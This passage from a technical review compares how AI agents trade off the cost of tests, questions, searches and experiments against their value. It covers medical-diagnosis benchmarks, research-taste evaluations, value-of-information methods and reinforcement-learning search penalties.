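| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel (o3) with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel (o3) without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels (o3) combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians, all generalists, worked only on the 56 most recent cases. The models did slightly better on those than on the full set, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the gap.

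For o3, a reasoning model from 2025, the panel mainly saved money. Without a budget, it cut the bill by 40%, while its gain in accuracy could be chance. Adding a budget halved the remaining bill and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about six cases in 304. Taken at face value, the panel without a budget cost an extra $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis compared with the panel with one. That could be worth it for a treatable cancer and not for an illness that clears up by itself, but the test counts every case equally.

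A low bill alone doesn't show that a model chose its tests well. Nori and colleagues describe a "false economy" in weaker models, which considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

The panel normally orders up to three tests at once. On the 56 recent cases, ordering one at a time gave the same accuracy, 83.9%, and cut the average bill from $5,084 to $3,991, because one result often makes the next test unnecessary. The main results still use batches because a patient would rather not wait for each result before giving the next blood sample.

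In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795. The panel saved money by thinking of a possible cause that no calculation over a fixed list of tests would have produced. In Chu and Huang's partner scenarios, by contrast, the prompt listed every option.

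Running the models cost about 15 cents per case, so an agent in this position should think for a long time before ordering anything.

### Objections and later studies

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more cost-effectively than physicians. The version that reached 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians. It spent less per correct diagnosis, about $8,400 against the physicians' $14,900, but that advantage depends on how fair the physicians' score is.

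In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the physicians had to work without textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues. Nori and colleagues reply that the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answers. They also accept that a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The reply justifies the ban on searching, but the 20% still measures what generalists can do from memory. The comparison between o3 and the panel doesn't depend on the physicians.

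The choice of cases is a bigger problem for studying how agents buy information. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raises the worry that the system finds rare diseases but doesn't recognise common ones. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so there was always something unusual to find. In an ordinary clinic, most such searches would find nothing, and a false alarm would lead to more tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

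The paper also acknowledges that the prices leave out risk, discomfort and delay. It uses money as a rough proxy for all three, but spending less can sometimes increase them. For example, ordering tests one at a time costs less but takes longer, which matters a lot if the patient's illness is getting worse.

Two benchmarks from 2026 use hospital records instead of teaching cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) covers real emergency visits for chest pain and puts a price on each piece of evidence. The best of ten open-weight models was right about half the time, and every model missed at least a quarter of the time-critical diagnoses. These cases are much closer to everyday practice, although the agent receives the medical history all at once instead of having to ask for it.

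*Safe to Stop?* (2026) presents a benchmark for when an agent should stop ordering tests, using 1,834 emergency visits that ended in one of nine abdominal diagnoses. The records can't show what tests the doctors didn't order would have found. If the agent orders a test with no recorded result, it pays the full price and gets no result. This avoids invented results, but it can penalize an agent for ordering a sensible test. The missing result may also hint that the real doctors saw no need for the test, which is the leak that led Nori and colleagues to invent results.

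An agent can also reach the correct diagnosis after a poor investigation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks, but only 28.8% of its runs passed a stricter standard that also requires every necessary clinical action and every question a doctor must ask. Some of the omissions may have been harmless in those cases, but a doctor can't know that beforehand.

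### Subtracting the price from the information

Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, put the weighing into a formula instead of a debate. Their method, CuriosiTree, picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{IG}(b,a)-\lambda\,\kappa(a),$$

where $\kappa(a)$ is the price and $\lambda$ is a fixed exchange rate between price and information.

The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, first lists the most likely diagnoses and scores each one. It then proposes twenty actions, five of each kind: reasoning further (price 1), searching Wikipedia (1), asking the patient (2) and ordering a laboratory test (3). For each action, it predicts the result under each listed diagnosis and checks which diagnoses would still fit. It rates an action as more informative when fewer diagnoses would still fit. The agent gives a diagnosis when its top candidate passes a confidence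 threshold, and abstains if the budget runs out first.

Cooper and colleagues call their prices largely arbitrary. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the prices also have little influence. A laboratory test costs 50% more than a question, but it ranks above the question if it would leave about 10% fewer candidates (taking natural logarithms).

The estimate of information also has a flaw. It assigns no value to a reply that rules out every listed diagnosis, even though that reply would show the agent that the true illness isn't on its list.

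In fifty simulated patients with lupus, CuriosiTree found the diagnosis more often and at lower cost than the same model did when it rated the actions itself and mostly chose to keep reasoning. CuriosiTree also chose some reasoning steps, and Cooper and colleagues examined 95 of them. The leading diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of these steps, while the model's uncertainty fell in 62%. Some of that added confidence may be justified, but the agent can pass the threshold by reasoning, without learning anything new about the patient.

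Older work on diagnosis shows an alternative. One method in *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search* (2012) divides information gain by price, which removes the need for $\lambda$ but still doesn't account for how the information will be used. Another method assigns a loss to each wrong diagnosis and recommends a test only if it is expected to reduce that loss by more than its price. A test that separates two illnesses with the same treatment would then be worth nothing. However, someone has to set the loss for every possible misdiagnosis.

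All of these methods are myopic, and *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) notes that myopic policies are generally not optimal.

### Which experiment to run next

Getting information in machine-learning research takes processor time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test, the Researcher, may only describe experiments in words. A fixed agent, the Coder (Claude Opus 4.8), programs and runs each experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Other models check that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and that the Coder doesn't offer advice. Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100, a processor for AI work.

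Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one task they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a raw pool of 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to find out, among other things, how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

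They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and limits. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the experts directly, so their multipliers are calculated through comparisons with other models closer to their level.

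| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert attempts | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ between tasks. The model refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25. The baseline is demanding because it is the best of several experts, while a model is judged on its average run.

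Opus 5.5's final scores, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, were only 14% above the experts'. Reaching a given result in half the time is valuable if the saved time has another use, but continuing for the other half raised the scores fairly little.

A Researcher who can't see the code might be at a disadvantage. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

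#### Thinking in place of experiments

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation.

More thinking also seems to make experiments more productive. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no effect. Each full run cost 53% more. If spending is even over a run, the variant reached the same score with 28% less processor time but for about 11% more money. That is a poor trade with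 one processor at $2.50 an hour, but the same reduction in processor time could save a lot of money with a thousand processors.

The multiplier includes only processor hours, not the Researcher's own tokens. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which 40 processor hours accounted for only $100. An expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

The experts were better at distinguishing real improvements from noise. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Measuring the noise is useful because it helps interpret later experiments, so a Researcher that valued each experiment separately would skip it.

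#### What the multiplier leaves out

Most of these experiments produce a candidate solution as well as information, like the pulls in a bandit problem. A Researcher with a good first idea gets a high multiplier even if it learns little afterwards. The multiplier therefore depends on good ideas and sound interpretation as well as informative experiments. Chu and Huang, by contrast, could price a single test and determine whether a model should have bought it.

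The tasks also provide a fast, accurate score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this version. But the models had to build their own measures of progress, as researchers usually do, and some of those measures were poor predictors of the real score.

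TasteVal also doesn't test how well the Researcher decides when to stop. The rules require the Researcher to use the entire processor budget, so saving an hour for another project has no value. Laboratories often end a line of experiments mainly to save resources for other projects.

Each run also starts with a problem that someone else chose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Both tests use researchers' choices as the standard, so a model would lose points even for a good project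 that nobody else had thought of.

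## Methods that make a model weigh a question against its cost

Nori and colleagues' diagnostic panel weighed prices in a debate, and the models in Chu and Huang's partner scenarios had to calculate without help whether a question was worth its cost. A designer can instead build this comparison into the agent. A program can do the calculation at every turn, a small trained component can predict its result, or the reward can include the cost during training.

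### Calculating the value of each question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the standard calculation to questions that an agent could ask its user. At each turn, a program takes a language model through these steps:

1. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want or each state the user might be in.
2. The program finds the action with the highest expected payoff.
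3. The model proposes a few questions, each with a short list of possible answers.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer in each possible state. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
5. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn, and the model estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given it.
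6. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, then subtracts its price to get a net value.

If the highest net value is positive, the agent asks that question and starts again. Otherwise, it commits to the best action.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a guessing game, the agent identifies one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, or one of 15 medical conditions for a payoff of 10. In the flight task, it sees five of a traveller's past choices and picks one of three new flights. In the shopping task, it buys a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers have removed details from the request. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, stopping at a set level of confidence, and letting the model decide when it was ready. The table compares the method with the best of these alternatives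 in each case, using the best setting for the number of questions or the confidence level. The guessing scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis.

| Task and model | Price 0.01: method / best alternative | Price 0.05: method / best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 / 14.40 | 9.07 / 8.30 |
| Guessing, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 / 5.96 | 4.05 / 3.79 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
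| Flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

This is a good result because only the alternatives had the benefit of hindsight. But the paper's headline lead of 1.36 points comes from a separate set of runs with Gemini on the guessing game at a price of 0.05, where the table shows a lead of only 0.26. In the same set of runs, the method lost to the best alternative by 0.90 at a price of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where the best policy was to ask nothing.

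The models also responded differently to price. When the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini dropped from 8.5 questions per animal game to 4.2, but GPT-4.1 only dropped from 11.8 to 11.5.

#### When the probabilities are wrong

As with the stopping rules, an overconfident agent commits too early. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for medical conditions than for animals, although a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as much as a wrong guess about an animal.

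The method can also assign value to a worthless question. Correctly updated beliefs average out to the starting belief, but the model makes a separate estimate for each imagined answer, so its estimates may not. Suppose it gives the cheapest flight a 60% chance of being the right one, then 80% after an imagined "yes" and 70% after an imagined "no". The question is worthless because the cheapest flight is the best choice in every case, yet if both answers are equally likely, its calculated value is 0.15. The sampled boards in Battleship avoid this error because all the probabilities come from one set of boards.

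Overestimating the value of a question seems to have helped in the animal game. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a blind guess is right 1% of the time, and one yes-or-no question can raise that to 2% at most. The first question is therefore worth at most 0.01, so if each question costs 0.05, an agent that correctly calculates one step ahead would guess at once. That would be a mistake, because seven good questions cost 0.35 in total and can tell 128 animals apart. In a game that Dong and colleagues print, the estimated value of the first question is 0.26. This overestimate kept the agent asking and so hid the weakness of a rule that looks only one question ahead. With the same rule, a model with better probabilities could have done worse.

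Looking one question ahead does less harm in the diagnoses because the stakes are high. By the same arithmetic, the first question is worth up to 0.67, and the printed estimate is 0.6. In that example, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence gave a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while an agent using the value rule asked thirteen and gave the correct one.

### Predicting the value in one pass

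With five candidate questions and two possible answers each, the belief updates alone take ten model calls per turn. *LAVOIR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) replaces the whole calculation with a prediction. A small language model reads a customer's message and gives a probability for each team that could handle it. An added component predicts how much asking about each missing fact would raise the probability of the correct team. Both outputs come from a single pass, which takes a median of 31 milliseconds.

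To train the component, Yılmaz and colleagues wrote rules that assign every complete customer profile to a team. A language model then wrote messages that state only some of the facts in a profile. Each message belongs to several profiles with different hidden facts. For each one, the training target is

$$t_k=\hat p_k(y^*)-\hat p_0(y^*),$$

where $y^*$ is the correct team, $\hat p_0$ is the model's probability before asking, and $\hat p_k$ is its probability after a simulated answer about fact $k$. The component can't tell from the message which profile it is dealing with, so its best prediction is the average gain over all of them.

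In use, the system asks the best question if its predicted value is above $c$ and the question limit allows it. Otherwise, it hands the case to a human if the probability of error, $1-\max_y p(y)$, is above $c_h$, and sends the customer to the most likely team if not. With $c=0.02$ and $c_h=0.3$, a system that is 60% sure will ask a question with a predicted value of 0.15, but will hand off the case if the best question has a value of only 0.01. With that same 0.01 question, a system that is 80% sure will send the customer to the most likely team.

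On new messages under familiar rules, one version asked 1.09 questions per conversation at $c=0.02$ and chose the right team 88.9% of the time. A policy that used the exact value of each next question performed almost the same, with 1.07 questions and 89.0% accuracy. When the system could also hand off conversations at $c_h=0.3$, it handed off 18% of them and chose the right team in 97.3% of the rest.

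However, LAVOIR's prediction can overstate the value of information. The average of $t_k$ rises whenever an answer makes the system more certain, even if the system would choose the same team anyway. For example, the rover at 0.85 would drill in the same place whatever its survey found, but this measure still gives the survey a value of 0.057, counting a correct choice as 1. At $c=0.02$, the rover would therefore run a useless survey. A higher threshold avoids this error but also excludes some useful questions.

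#### Unfamiliar conversations

The first version trained on a broad mix of data asked far too much outside its training data. It would have asked a question in 93% of a set of requests to services such as ride booking, where the missing details could not change the right choice. It gave high values to facts that merely sounded important, such as the fare. Yılmaz and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each prediction, which now had to lie between 0 and 1, by

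$$G(p)=1-\sum_y p(y)^2.$$

If the probabilities are accurate, no answer can be worth more than $G$ on LAVOIR's measure. A system that is choosing between two teams and is 99% sure of one has a $G$ of about 0.02, so it can hardly ever justify a question. The cap cut the rate from 93% to 8.6%.

The capped system's choices about when to ask also made sense in 918 real customer-service conversations. Reading the agent's first reply and the customer's response raised accuracy by 8.3 points in the cases where LAVOIR would have asked a question, and made no difference in the others. These conversations had already taken place, so this doesn't test how customers would respond to LAVOIR's own questions.

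The cap works only if the system's confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right. In the same conversations, it was wrong in 19% of the cases where it was at least 99% confident, and the cap stops it from asking in those cases. It also did badly when it had to apply routing rules it had not seen in training. Before asking anything, it chose correctly 51–52% of the time, although the messages contained enough information to choose correctly 67% of the time.

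### Putting a price on each search during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. A designer can put a price on searching by subtracting an amount $\alpha$ for each of $m$ searches, or by multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda$ for each:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha m\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\lambda^m.$$

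Under the first reward, searching pays when the chance of a correct answer from memory is below $p_{\text{ret}}-\alpha$, where $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance after one search. Under the second, it pays below $\lambda p_{\text{ret}}$, as in the retrieval rule of Ding and colleagues. If a search leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the price sets the confidence below which the model should search:

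| Price | Search if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| Subtract 0.05 per search | 75% |
| Subtract 0.30 per search | 50% |
| Multiply by 0.9 per search | 72% |
| Multiply by 0.5 per search | 40% |

The model attempts each question several times. On questions it can already answer well, the attempts without a search score higher, so nobody has to specify how confident the model should be.

The two rewards differ when no search can lead to a correct answer. The multiplied reward is then zero after one search or ten, which gives the model no incentive to stop, while a subtracted penalty still lowers the reward with every search. This difference could matter a lot in practice. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a search tool improved their accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but made them 12.8% worse at declining to answer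 unanswerable ones. Most models also used the most search resources on the unanswerable questions.

#### Paying per search

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025), first released as *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, multiplies the reward by a penalty that depends on how many searches the question needed. The training software compares several attempts at the same question. In one version, if the correct attempt with the fewest searches used $n$, a correct attempt with $m$ searches scores $\lambda^{m-n}$. The first search therefore carries no penalty on a question that the model never answers correctly from memory. In the strictest version, an attempt that searched scores zero if any other attempt was right without searching. If four other attempts answer from memory and searches succeed 80% of the time, searching then earns a higher expected reward only when the model's confidence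 in its own answer is below about 25%.

This type of reward has a weakness at the start of training. If the model searches on every attempt, nothing shows that searching was unnecessary, so the model isn't penalized and keeps searching. Gul and colleagues therefore first train the model on 1,000 example questions in which software picks the number of searches at random, from zero to two. About 35% of the example answers are wrong, but this does little harm because the examples only have to make the model vary how much it searches.

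A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained separately on three sets of questions. Questions in one set, Natural Questions, usually require one fact to answer, while those in the other two require several.

| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy / searches | HotPotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% / 0 | 26.5% / 0 | 9.2% / 0 |
| Free searches (Search-R1) | 57.3% / 1.00 | 56.3% / 3.00 | 45.4% / 2.98 |
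| Earlier priced method (OTC) | 58.9% / 1.00 | 44.8% / 0.81 | 39.6% / 1.57 |
| MASH, strictest price | 56.4% / 0.64 | 53.3% / 1.10 | 46.2% / 1.64 |

MASH cut searches by 36% to 63% compared with searching without a penalty, and changed accuracy by at most 3 points. The random examples and the strict penalty had different effects. With the examples and OTC's milder penalty, accuracy on HotPotQA rose from 44.8% to 55.4%, but the model still searched on every question in Natural Questions.

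The earlier title refers to a useful side effect. If a developer takes away the search tool, an attempt to search can count as "I don't know". The model then declines questions about as well as models that other researchers trained specifically to decline. But it has learned to compare memory with search, not to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. For example, if memory gives the right answer 8% of the time, search does so 10%, and each search halves the reward, the model should answer from memory. It would then give an answer that is wrong 92% of the time instead of declining.

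#### Separating the decision from the answer

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaSearch* that penalizing all searches, whether needed or not, may teach a model to search less without making it better at choosing when to search. They first train the model to answer both with and without search. For each question, they then sample several answers from the model's memory and label the question "no search needed" if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. In a second stage, they train the model to reason about whether it needs to search and then predict the label.

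AdaSearch needs no explicit penalty for searching, because its threshold for correct answers has the same function. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% has the same effect as lowering the penalty. AdaSearch chose when to search more accurately than the penalty-based methods it was compared with, and its answers were only slightly less accurate than those of a model that always searches.

Neither approach checks whether the model used what it found. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers gives the same score to a model that relies on a document and to one that searches, ignores the result and answers from memory. The paper's own reward gives the model credit for relying on retrieved evidence when the question required it and for answering directly when memory was enough. It also includes a limited penalty for repeated searches.

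Some commercial models already search selectively. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five of them on well-known facts and on news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the questions about well-known facts, while Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions. The two selective models did worse when the news questions contained no explicit sign of a recent date, so they were partly reacting to the wording. The test also put no price on searches, so it doesn't show whether the models would search less if searches became expensive.

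### Learning to respond to a stated price

A model trained at one cost cannot detect that the cost has changed. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by putting the costs in the prompt and varying them during training.

Their assistant gets questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It can guess, answer for both teams, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

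$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,n_{\text{questions}}-\beta\,n_{\text{words}},$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the last term counts the words in the final answer. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 15 points, the assistant should ask at $\alpha=2$ but not at $\alpha=20$. If answering for both teams would achieve the same with ten extra words, that is worth doing at $\beta=0.7$, where the words cost 7 points, but not at $\beta=5$, where they cost 50.

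A second copy of the model, Gemma 2 9B, plays the user. For each question and pair of prices, the researchers generate many conversations and find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all the question's possible meanings. Averaging prevents the assistant from learning from a lucky guess. They train it on the best conversations that follow that sequence, then repeat the process twice with the improved assistant.

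The table shows how often each model asked a question as the price rose:

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as their cost rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but it used so many long answers that it still earned a lower reward than the much smaller trained model on ambiguous questions.

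On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant earned an average of 54.3, compared with 33.0 for the same model when it only reasoned about the prices, 42.4 for always answering directly and 45.5 for always asking first. Its choices on individual questions were less reliable. When a price rise from 0 to 20 changed whether it was best to ask, the assistant switched correctly 62% of the time on these questions and 45% on general knowledge questions.

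The assistant also responded sensibly to prices it had not seen in training, with behavior that fell between its behavior at the neighboring trained prices. This is evidence that it can interpolate between known prices, but it doesn't show how the assistant would respond to a price far above 20. The experiment allowed at most one question per conversation, so the assistant never had to decide when to stop asking.

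### When training cuts exploration short

A penalty for gathering information pushes a model to explore less, but training can do this even without one. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandit problems that lasted 50 rounds. The tests lasted 300 rounds.

One version of the training rewarded the model for choosing the same arm as UCB, a standard method that picks the arm with the highest

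$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the number of rounds. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that slowly grows while the player ignores an arm, so UCB eventually tries every arm again. The trained model usually wrote $\log(N(a)+1)$ in place of $\log t$. With $C=0.5$ and an arm pulled twice, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, while the model's bonus stays at 0.37, so an arm that starts badly may never be pulled again.

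| Player | Average reward, 300 rounds | Chose the best arm | Never chose the best arm after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Training therefore raised the average reward but introduced a failure that the untrained model never had. The last column comes from 64 games, so 7.8% is five games and UCB's 3.1% is two, a difference that chance could explain. The formula is stronger evidence because it shows why the model would permanently abandon an arm. The trained model also tended to choose the best arm either almost always or almost never within a game.

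Chen and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in the training data. Once UCB has found a good arm, it mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model that always does this matches UCB on most rounds. The few rounds in which UCB explores have little effect on the score. A search agent trained mostly on easy questions could have the same problem, since it would rarely see a case in which one more search changed the result. MASH's random examples address a similar problem by making sure the model tries each option.

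### What the methods need and how they adapt

| Method | What someone must supply | When the price changes | Added computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Possible user states, payoffs, a price | Change one number | Many model calls per turn |
| Yılmaz and colleagues | Answer options, missing facts, rules for making training data | Change one number | One pass of a small model per turn |
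| Gul and colleagues | Questions with known answers, a search tool | Train again | None |
| Lin and colleagues, AdaSearch | Questions with known answers, a search tool, a threshold | Label and train the decision again | One reasoning step per question |
| Berant and colleagues | Ambiguous questions with their meanings, a simulated user | Change the prompt, within the trained range | None |

The calculation at each turn suits decisions where a few dozen model calls matter little compared with a mistake or an unnecessary test. It is also the easiest method to apply to a new task, because it needs no training. LAVOIR is a better fit for a support desk with fixed categories and thousands of messages a day. Probe and Prefill, which reads a model's need for a tool from its hidden states, also lets a developer change its threshold without retraining the model.

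In all five methods, someone other than the agent sets the price or threshold. When an agent draws on a limited stock, the right price is the shadow price, which can change after every action. The budget-aware tree search responds to what is left, but it doesn't estimate what a particular observation is worth. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how training shapes information seeking, describes newer methods that come closer. One of them, called "One Policy, Any Budget", trains a model across different search budgets and reports gains at budgets not seen in training. Another, AutoSearch, learns how deep to search by judging the answers the model could give partway through.

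CoBRA, also in the review, compares attempts at the same question with and without a tool, so the reward reflects the difference the tool made. That difference is known only after both attempts, but an agent in use must predict it before searching. Huang and colleagues list this prediction as an open problem when prices and the quality of sources change. Learned habits can also depend on the search engine, since query wording that works well with one is less effective with another. A model that moves to a worse search engine needs a new estimate of what a search is worth, even if the price per search stays the same.
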